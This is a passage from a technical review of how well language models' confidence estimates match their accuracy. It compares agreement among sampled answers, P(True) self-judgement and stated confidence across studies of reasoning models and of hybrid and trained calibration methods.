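Ding measured agreement again on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 but was right on only 58 percent of the questions, and its ECE was 0.35. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63 percent and had an ECE of 0.24. Agreement therefore isn't always better calibrated in newer and larger models, at least on questions this hard.

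### Questions about tables

Agreement also did better on questions about data in tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) tested several commercial and open models on 836 questions from TableBench, which covers numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis. For agreement, Voss sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.7 and scored the most common one. For P(True), the model gave one answer and then, in a separate turn, judged whether that answer was correct.

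| Model | Accuracy, most common answer | Accuracy, single answer | Agreement ECE | P(True) ECE | Agreement AUROC | P(True) AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.425 | 0.330 | 0.223 | 0.502 | 0.854 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.388 | 0.371 | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.814 | 0.423 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.323 | 0.633 | 0.828 | 0.699 |

The two methods scored different answers, as in 2023, but the accuracies indicate how much this could affect the comparison. Voting raised Llama's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, which might explain about a third of agreement's advantage in ECE. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than a point, which is negligible compared with the 0.31 difference in ECE.

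The wording of the self-judgement probably contributed to its high ECE. Voss asked each model about "your answer", and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) rises when an answer appears to be the model's own.

Gemini's results show why ECE alone is not enough for choosing a method. Its P(True) scores had by far the lowest ECE of the three models' P(True) scores, but their AUROC was 0.423, meaning that the model tended to score its wrong answers slightly higher than its right ones. Choosing which answers to check at random would therefore work better than using those scores.

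### Two newer models on 99 trivia questions

The most recent comparison, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), has a less clear result. It tested DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions and kept 99 of them. Each model gave a short answer with a stated confidence, then judged the probability that the answer was true in a second call. It then answered the original question again in three further calls, and the agreement score was the fraction of those answers that matched the first.

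The study calls the second-call score P(True), but the model reports it as a number. The researchers neither read it from token probabilities nor counted True/False verdicts, so it is closer to a stated confidence given after the answer. The table calls it self-judged probability:

| Model and score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, agreement | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek, self-judged probability | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
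| DeepSeek, stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| Sonnet, agreement | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.790 |
| Sonnet, self-judged probability | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.959 |
| Sonnet, stated with the answer | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |

Agreement had the lower ECE for DeepSeek, and self-judgement did for Sonnet. Self-judgement was much better at ranking answers for both models. The confidence each model stated with its answer had the lowest ECE, as it did in most of the GPT-3.5-turbo tests.

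DeepSeek's self-judged probabilities were too low, averaging 0.776 when the model was right 90.9 percent of the time. The difference of 0.133 equals the ECE, so the model wasn't appreciably overconfident in any bin. Since these scores ranked answers well, raising them would probably correct most of the error.

Sonnet's agreement scores were also mostly too low. The model was right 91.9 percent of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.081 of the ECE of 0.144. With three extra samples, one differing answer lowers the score to 0.67, and small samples raise the ECE of agreement even for a well-calibrated model. The temperatures weren't matched either. DeepSeek gave its first answer at a temperature of 0 and the other three at 0.8, while Sonnet's interface doesn't let users set the temperature.

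The sample is too small to say which method is better calibrated for either model. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.92 for every answer would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 on ten bins of ten answers, which is roughly the size of the differences between agreement and self-judgement here. The AUROCs depend on only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet.

Agreement ranks answers poorly in large part because some errors were unanimous. All three extra samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A correct answer can at best tie with an error that has full agreement, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The AUROC for DeepSeek's agreement therefore couldn't exceed 5/9 + 4/9 × 0.5, or 0.778, and it came close at 0.765. Sonnet's limit was 0.875, so its 0.790 must also reflect correct answers with low agreement.

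### How wording and wrong labels affect the result

Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and reworded the self-judgement prompt in two ways. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one.

Rewording the prompt changed the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. It moved four to nine of the 99 answers across a threshold of 0.8, so a user who accepted answers above that threshold would have made a different decision on those answers. For DeepSeek, the first new prompt raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944. For Sonnet, the two new prompts lowered it from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

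All of these AUROCs are well above agreement's, so self-judgement's lead in ranking doesn't depend on one particular prompt. Its ECE is less certain because the study doesn't report ECE for the new prompts, and average shifts of 0.04 to 0.08 are large enough to change a comparison in which the two methods differ by about 0.07.

The researchers also checked by hand every answer that the software had marked wrong. They found four correct answers among DeepSeek's supposed errors and three among Sonnet's. In one case, the software had failed to match "Hazell" with "James Hazell". In another, the dataset gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. The researchers dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed. These changes raised measured accuracy from 86 to 90.9 percent for DeepSeek and from 88 to 91.9 percent for Sonnet.

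The check didn't cover the answers that the software had marked right. Correcting any mistakes among those would have lowered the accuracy again. The same software also decided whether the extra samples agreed with the first answer, and the study doesn't mention correcting those matches. If it sometimes treated two forms of a name as different answers, it would have lowered the agreement scores, and the main fault in Sonnet's agreement scores is that they are too low.

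Wrong labels matter most when a model is right nearly all the time. If a correct answer given with a confidence of 1 is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident, which can add 0.01 to the ECE on a 99-question test. Four such mistakes could add 0.04, more than the ECE of 0.029 that DeepSeek's stated confidence had after the corrections.

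## What changes when the model reasons at length before it answers or judges?

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, and the models often try alternatives and check their own steps. This working can run to thousands of tokens, and it changes where a model's uncertainty shows up.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) quotes a problem in which one person catches the flu and 196 people have had it after two rounds of infection. The model must work out how many people each infected person infects per round. The correct equation is (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13. A model that leaves out the people the first person infects in the second round writes 1 + x + x² = 196, gets about 13.5 and may answer 14.

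Suppose a model writes the correct equation 60 percent of the time and the wrong one 40 percent. It may then give a probability of 0.99 to the answer 13 after the correct equation and to the answer 14 after the wrong one, so the final answer's probability doesn't show the 60–40 split. Agreement among sampled answers does show it, because it averages over different chains of reasoning, provided that each sample starts from the question rather than from the end of an existing chain. But agreement isn't necessarily calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted, and found, that written reasoning breaks its calibration in base models.

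### When the model can see its own working

A True/False verdict on the answer 14 depends on what else is in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the question and the answer, the model has to evaluate the answer independently. If it also contains the working, the model may simply accept the argument for 14. But the working also contains a sign of an error, because it gives 13.5 for a quantity that should be a whole number.

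Finlay and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a model can estimate:

- before reasoning: P(correct | question)
- after answering: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

In the example, the first should be 0.6. The second should be close to 1 after sound working and close to 0 after faulty working, so it still averages 0.6 over all the solutions the model might write. A model that endorses everything it writes gives 1 every time, so over many problems like this one it would be overconfident by 0.4.

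The model that Finlay and colleagues trained did use the clue. On the flu problem, it stated a confidence of 0.8 before reasoning and 0.3 after answering 14.

### 685,000 responses to science questions

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, February 2026) compared agreement, P(True) and stated confidence on long written answers. It covered seven instruction-tuned models from Mistral, Meta, Google and Qwen, and five reasoning models: two sizes of GPT-OSS, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

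The researchers took 250 questions from each of eight datasets and sampled ten responses per prompt. Five of the datasets are multiple-choice (MMLU, an easy and a hard set of ARC science questions, SciQ and GPQA), and three require a calculation (GSM8K, SVAMP and the college-level SciBench). On GPQA, the reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per response and the instruction-tuned models averaged 1,123.

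Agreement among sampled answers gave the most reliable calibration. Answers that appeared more often in the samples were more often correct, on both the multiple-choice and the calculation questions, and answers varied more on the harder datasets.

Most models put nearly all the probability on either True or False, and several gave almost every answer a P(True) close to 1. The calibration curves showed no meaningful relation between P(True) and correctness. Müller and colleagues suggest that the model has already committed to one line of reasoning by the time it classifies the answer. That fits the idea that the model tends to endorse the reasoning that precedes its verdict, but they didn't test verdicts with the reasoning hidden.

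Stated confidence was also poor. The instruction-tuned models gave only a few high values, which had no meaningful relation to accuracy. The reasoning models did slightly better, especially GPT-OSS on GPQA and SciBench.

They also tested claim-conditioned probability, which scores each token by the share of its likely alternatives' probability that belongs to tokens agreeing with it in meaning, then multiplies the scores. This method fails on long answers because the product shrinks with length, whether or not the answer is right. If every token scored 0.999, an answer of 1,123 tokens would score 0.33 and one of 4,194 tokens would score 0.015.

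Müller and colleagues plot each method's ECE for every pair of model and dataset, but they rely mainly on the calibration curves, because ECE mostly reflects accuracy when nearly all scores are close to 1.

The agreement curves also need careful reading, because on the multiple-choice datasets the models judged one option at a time instead of choosing among them. Each of the ten samples was a True/False verdict on a single option, with its own reasoning. Suppose seven verdicts on an option are "correct" and three are "incorrect". The seven score 0.7, the three score 0.3, and exactly one side is right. Across all options with that split, accuracy at 0.3 and accuracy at 0.7 must therefore add up to 1. When the verdicts split evenly, accuracy must be exactly 0.5, so the middle of the curve lies on the diagonal whatever the model does.

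Agreement also tracked accuracy on the calculation questions, which have no such symmetry. The multiple-choice results also suggest that repeated verdicts may be useful if the model reasons afresh each time, even when the token probability of a single verdict is not. However, the models were judging supplied options, three quarters of which were wrong, rather than their own answers.

### How instruction-tuned and reasoning models differ

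In a separate multiple-choice experiment, Müller and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. This time the models saw all the options together. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, much more than their base versions did.

Results for the reasoning models differed by developer. GPT-OSS and Mistral's Magistral gave probabilities as extreme as those of the instruction-tuned models. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 reasoning models spread their probability more widely and were better calibrated, apparently because their reasoning kept several options open for longer. Müller and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in training, which the companies don't disclose. The result for Magistral is less certain because the model rarely finished reasoning, so the researchers had to cut it off and add a sentence telling it to answer.

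Considering alternative answers while reasoning may not help with True/False verdicts. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the thinking versions of Qwen3 gave P(True) scores close to 0 or 1 on most datasets.

Müller and colleagues argue that raising the temperature can't fix probabilities this extreme, though they didn't run a temperature sweep to check. If the logits of two options differ by 20, for example, the temperature of 2.5 that corrected Anthropic's 2022 models still gives the leading option a probability of 0.9997. A higher temperature would lower it further, but they believe that the differences between gaps this large are mostly noise.

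### Reasoning models state their confidence more accurately

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured only stated confidence. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and then chose one of ten labels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The questions were 1,000 each from TriviaQA, from NonambigQA (another set of factual questions), and from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

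The table gives the ECE of each reasoning model, with its ordinary counterpart in brackets:

| Reasoning model (counterpart) | TriviaQA | NonambigQA | MMLU-Pro, not mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen (Qwen2.5) | 0.042 (0.129) | 0.195 (0.297) | 0.039 (0.230) |
| OR1-Preview (Qwen2.5) | 0.052 (0.129) | 0.219 (0.297) | 0.030 (0.230) |
| GLM-Z1 (GLM-4) | 0.029 (0.084) | 0.209 (0.246) | 0.124 (0.250) |
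| EXAONE-Deep (EXAONE 3.5) | 0.104 (0.130) | 0.288 (0.302) | 0.191 (0.285) |

Higher accuracy can't explain the calibration gains on factual questions. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 72.7 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly, and Qwen2.5 answered 71.8 percent correctly. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower ECE.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC together in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, but their full results contain four exceptions, which makes the count 32. All four involve models in the table, on datasets it leaves out. R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, GLM-Z1 had a lower AUROC than GLM-4 on both mathematical sets, and EXAONE-Deep had a lower AUROC than EXAONE 3.5 on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. The figures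 for two other reasoning models, QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3, are identical on every dataset, so one set is probably a copying error. Without those two models, the reasoning model was still better on all three measures in 20 of 24 combinations.

### What happens when someone edits the working

The best evidence that stated confidence depends on the visible reasoning comes from an experiment in which Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked for the answer and confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed the alternatives and changes of mind, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. These are the results on TriviaQA:

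| Reasoning the model could see | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the final reflection on confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of mind | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Editing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, but it did change confidence. When the reasoning argued only for the answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. The model seems to use the alternatives it rejected to judge how far to trust the answer. If a summary of the reasoning leaves them out, a later judgement may well be overconfident.

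Removing the expressions of doubt made the model overconfident but better at ranking its answers, because it gave nearly all of them one of two confidence levels. Most answers at 95 percent were right, and most at 65 percent were wrong.

Ordinary models can benefit from the same kind of reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. The other two ordinary models they tested improved less.

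### Longer thinking about how sure the experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different task. They took statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, in which scientists label their confidence in each finding as low, medium, high or very high. They hid the labels and asked models to guess them. A second dataset used the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer.

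Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lets users set a thinking budget, the number of tokens the model may spend on reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues varied it from zero to 24,576:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Climate labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| Best budget, between 64 and 192 | 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

The model also overestimated the scientists' confidence more when it reasoned longer, by 6 percent with no thinking and by 21.3 percent with 384 tokens of thinking. On the cancer ratings, the overestimate grew from 15.6 to 35.6 percent with 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9 to about 62 percent.

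The climate test has only 300 statements, so the rise from 41.7 to 45.0 percent represents ten statements, and the fall from there to 35.7 percent represents 28. Choosing the best and worst of the reasoning budgets tested also exaggerates the difference between them. The growing overestimate is more convincing because it appears in both datasets.

Lacombe and colleagues also let the model search the web, which raised its accuracy on the climate labels to 88.3 percent. They conclude that access to information matters more than longer reasoning. But the label appears directly after each statement in the published reports, so the searches may often have turned up the answer.

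### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* also measures stated confidence, but in models trained to give it. Finlay and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They rewarded correct answers and added a reward that rose as the squared difference between stated confidence and a target fell.

Two of the training methods differ mainly in whether the model states its confidence before it reasons or after it answers. Both use the same target, the share of the model's 32 attempts at the problem that were correct. In the full CALIBER method, the model states its confidence at both points. CALIBER trains the first estimate on that same target and the second on whether the particular answer was correct. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter model, and the CALIBER results are for the second estimate.

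| Dataset | ECE, before | ECE, after | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.508 | 0.787 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.190 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.571 | 0.733 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.495 | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.756 | 0.492 | 0.399 | 0.487 | 0.683 | 0.673 |

On BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems like those used in training, confidence stated before reasoning had a very low ECE but an AUROC close to chance. The model was right 83 percent of the time and seems to have reported a confidence close to that for every problem. When the questions changed, that confidence no longer matched the model's accuracy.

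Confidence estimated before reasoning can't take into account mistakes the model has yet to make, so it will unavoidably be somewhat worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the larger CALIBER-trained model's average confidence before reasoning was 0.90 for questions it went on to answer correctly and 0.89 for those it got wrong. After it had answered, the averages were 0.80 and 0.53. For the smaller model, reasoning widened the gap between the two averages from 0.13 to 0.27.

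Swapping the two targets raised ECE on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA at both model sizes. On BigMathDigits, it raised ECE for the larger model and lowered it very slightly for the smaller one, so the matched targets seem to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

### Why the studies disagree

The results of Yoon and colleagues and Lacombe and colleagues conflict mostly because the tasks differed. Yoon and colleagues asked how likely a model's own answer was to be right, while Lacombe and colleagues asked how sure scientists were of a published statement. A model could know exactly how often its guesses about scientists' confidence were right and still guess too high. Lacombe and colleagues' result is therefore more about knowledge of expert opinion than about calibration as measured by ECE, which they didn't report.

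The two studies also varied different things. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. When they made reasoning models think for longer, by adding "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with reasoning improving calibration only up to a point.

Much of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared when Yoon and colleagues repeated their test asking for a plain number instead of one of the ten labels. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model had a higher ECE than its counterpart in three of four pairs, although two of the differences were tiny. GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.306, against 0.217 for GLM-4. The reasoning model still had a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, so the improvement in ranking is more robust than the improvement in calibration.

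Training can cancel the benefit. Finlay and colleagues included models that were rewarded only for correct answers but still reasoned before stating a confidence. This training raised ECE on all four datasets at both model sizes, even though it usually improved accuracy. On GPQA, the larger model's accuracy rose from 0.540 to 0.599 while its ECE rose from 0.248 to 0.400. The two final figures add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if the model claimed near-certainty every time. Its AUROC was 0.503. Long reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee useful stated confidence, and differences in training may explain why Müller and colleagues found such different behaviour in models from different developers.

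Even the finding about ranking may not extend to long answers with many parts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark that checks each small part of a long answer against an exact solution. On SALT, reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence worse at ranking, whether the reasoning came from the prompt or from training. This may be because a single chain of reasoning supports every part of the answer, including the wrong ones.

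## Can the two signals be combined, or one used to train the other?

Combining two confidence scores can help if they fail on different answers. A model may repeat the same mistake in every sample and still call it false when asked to check it. Or it may give an answer only three times in ten and then endorse it. Averaging agreement with P(True) softens the error in both cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these scores:

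| Answers | Agreement | P(True) | Average | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 54 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 12 |

Each score alone has an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.60. Averaging the two gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.71.

Now suppose both methods give 0.9 to the same 80 answers, 60 of them correct, and 0.3 to the other 20, 6 of them correct. Averaging the two scores changes neither value, so the ECE stays at 0.12. Popular myths could cause shared errors like these, and showing the model its own samples before it judges an answer, as Kadavath and colleagues did, could make them more common.

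Averaging can also turn two calibrated scores into a miscalibrated one. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the two scores make independent errors. If both scores for an answer are 0.8, the odds that it is right are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94, but the average is still 0.8.

### Hybrid scores that need no training

BSDetector, an early hybrid from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023), takes a fixed weighted average, with a weight of 0.7 on consistency among sampled answers and 0.3 on the model's own verdict. The verdict counts as 1 for "Correct", 0 for "Incorrect" and 0.5 for "Not sure", according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). If the consistency is 1, the score can't fall below 0.7 even when the verdict is "Incorrect",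 so this hybrid offers limited protection against mistakes that the model repeats across samples.

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested two other hybrids on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In one, the model gives five answers and states its confidence in each. The score is the total confidence in the most common answer divided by the total confidence in all five. If three answers are Canberra at 90 percent each and two are Sydney at 60 percent each, the score is 270/390, or 0.69, compared with 0.6 for agreement alone. The score is closer to agreement than to stated confidence, because if all five answers are Canberra, it is 1 even when the model states only 10 percent confidence in each.

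The other hybrid, CoCoA, multiplies two measures of doubt: the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and its average difference in meaning from ten other samples. Software rescales the products across the dataset to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts them from 1. CoCoA uses the probability of the answer's tokens, not a True/False verdict, so it doesn't test agreement combined with P(True). The table gives the ECE of each score:

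| Dataset | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence weighted by agreement | Agreement | Token probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 | 0.168 | not tested | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 | 0.233 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.335 | 0.145 | not tested | 0.104 | 0.081 |

CoCoA had the lowest ECE on SQuAD and GSM8K, but plain agreement did better on TriviaQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the weighted score had the lowest ECE of all, 0.146, when the five answers came from a single request. Most of these figures come from 300 to 500 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

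On TriviaQA, accepting only answers with a CoCoA score above 0.8 raised accuracy from 61 to 87 percent and kept 53 percent of the answers. But the scale depends on the other answers in the dataset, so a cut-off of 0.8 may mean something different on new questions. Also, because CoCoA multiplies two measures of doubt, the result is zero whenever all the samples agree, however improbable the answer's wording. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two doubts instead.

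Ding combined confidence scores for GPT-4.1 mini by averaging their ranks over 50 GPQA questions. The combination had the lowest ECE, 0.13, but with so few questions the differences between the scores could be due to chance. The low ECE may also be largely a coincidence, because ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 on any set of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini gets roughly half of GPQA right. If it got 90 percent of the questions right, the same kind of score would have an ECE of at least 0.4.

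There is stronger evidence that combining scores improves ranking. Del and colleagues took an equal average of agreement and stated confidence for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They measured stated confidence as the mean over the samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROC, with the number of samples in each heading:

| Subject | Stated, 1 | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 8 | Average of both, 2 | Average of both, 8 |
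|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and related subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

With two samples, averaging agreement and stated confidence ranked answers better than either score alone did with eight samples. Agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, but stated confidence can rank the answers within each of those groups. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as neither was zero. The gain was largest where the two scores were least correlated, as the 100-question example would suggest.

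The average did less well on law questions, where stated confidence from one sample had an AUROC of only 0.574. With two samples, the average scored 0.654, slightly below the 0.668 for agreement over eight samples. Del and colleagues didn't measure ECE, so their results don't show that the average is better calibrated.

### Training the verdict to match agreement

Agreement can also be used to train self-judgement without an answer key. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each training question and measured the model's probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether each one was correct. The target for an answer is the total "Yes" probability of the samples that match it, divided by the total for all the samples. They then fine-tuned the model to bring its "Yes" probability for a single answer close to this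 target.

Huang and colleagues tested three models on six datasets, three of which contributed no training questions. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.137 to 0.038 on GSM8K and from 0.126 to 0.086 on MathQA, which was not used in training. Ranking, measured by AUROC, got worse in five of the 18.

The largest improvements are probably exaggerated. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.874 on GSM8K, although it got 89 percent of the questions right. Overconfidence could account for no more than 0.11 of that error, so its average "Yes" probability must have been close to zero. The model may have put its probability on another token, perhaps a different spelling of "yes". Dividing the "Yes" probability by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" might have removed much of the error without training.

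The target also has the main weakness of agreement. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the numerator equals the denominator, so the target is 1 whatever the verdicts were. Training on this target then teaches the model to judge its most consistent mistakes to be true.

Zollo and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use agreement to correct a confidence score computed from one answer. For a set of questions without an answer key, they check whether a second sampled answer matches the first. They then use isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts the score into the expected rate of agreement and never falls as the score rises. If 200 answers score about 0.95 and a second sample matches 140 of them, the curve would convert 0.95 to about 0.7. A single comparison is a very noisy measure of agreement on one question, but the noise averages out over many questions. Once the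 curve is fitted, each new question needs only one answer.

### A planned test that failed on Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach a small chat model to state a confidence that reflected ten of its own sampled answers. Its author registered the method and a stopping rule before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, the training target rose with the number of correct answers, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten.

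The study calls this measure self-consistency, but the measure counts correct answers rather than matching ones. Kadavath and colleagues' ground truth P(IK) does the same. Training therefore requires an answer key, and it can teach the model to assign low confidence to errors that plain agreement would miss.

Training used only questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This filter kept 1,107 questions and removed nearly every example with a low target. Almost all the remaining targets were 95 percent, so the model could fit them by always claiming high confidence. After training, AUROC on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. Under the registered rule, the project had to stop.

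In an unplanned experiment, the author then tried again without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When the author shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each question with its own target. Accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points lower than before training.

The retrained model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 95 or 5 percent. Answers at 95 percent were right 77 percent of the time, and those at 5 percent were right 22 percent of the time. The study doesn't report ECE, but these figures imply about 0.18. The two values reflect the training data, in which all ten samples were correct for 963 questions, none were correct for 729, and only 308 questions fell in between. Replacing 95 and 5 with 77 and 22 would nearly calibrate the scores on similar questions.

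The study also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, but computing that score requires knowing which answers are correct, so it isn't a fair measure of how well agreement would work for a user.

### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, change the answers so that agreement becomes a better guide. Their method, CSR, uses reinforcement learning on groups of eight responses to the same question. Let Q be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the share of the other seven responses that agree with it. The reward is:

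Q + λ × [ Q × p + (1 − Q) × (1 − p) ]

Correct responses get a higher reward when they agree with others, and wrong responses get a higher reward when they disagree. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. It starts below 1 so that a lone correct response still gets a higher reward than the wrong ones. If one response is correct and the other seven give seven different wrong answers, the correct response gets 1 and each wrong one gets λ. Later in training, correct responses are more common and can also get the agreement bonus.

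The first Q in the formula is essential. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the agreement part alone, accuracy fell to about 3 percent within 2,000 examples, because varied wrong answers earned a high reward.

They trained three chat models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on three datasets that they hadn't used for training. The confidence score was exp(−semantic entropy) over 16 samples, which is 1 if all the samples agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. The table gives the ECE, with the last two columns averaged over TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open:

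| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Three new datasets, before | Three new datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.305 | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.109 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.141 |

CSR lowered the average ECE across all four datasets from 0.173 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral. Training on correctness alone left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.186, 0.258 and 0.206. CSR also raised the average AUROC for all three models. For Llama and Mistral, though, most of the improvement in ECE was on HotpotQA, with modest gains on the other datasets.

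CSR probably does little to correct a wrong answer that the model already gives in every sample. The training algorithm compares each response with the others in its group, and if all eight give the same wrong answer, they earn the same reward, so the model gets no signal to change it.

### CalibSFT and its grouped confidence score

Reasoning models tend to state only a few high confidence values, and reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes CalibSFT, a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale.

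For each training question, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Qwen3-8B. They set each response's confidence target by averaging the share of the 50 that were correct with the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 40 percent of the responses to a question are correct, a correct one gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The team trained on equal numbers of responses at each target value and used only the correct responses to teach reasoning.

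They also tested a score that groups the sampled answers, usually four per question. Adding CalibSFT before reinforcement learning reduced this score's ECE from 17.62 to 9.67 percentage points on mathematics, the subject of the training questions, and from 30.53 to 18.19 on other subjects.

The score that the paper calls self-consistency is the mean stated confidence of the responses in the largest group. If two of four responses agree, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and the other two give different answers, the score is 0.9 while plain agreement is 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that CalibSFT improves the calibration of agreement. Stated confidence without grouping improved by similar amounts, from 14.46 to 8.59 points on mathematics and from 31.17 to 18.20 elsewhere.

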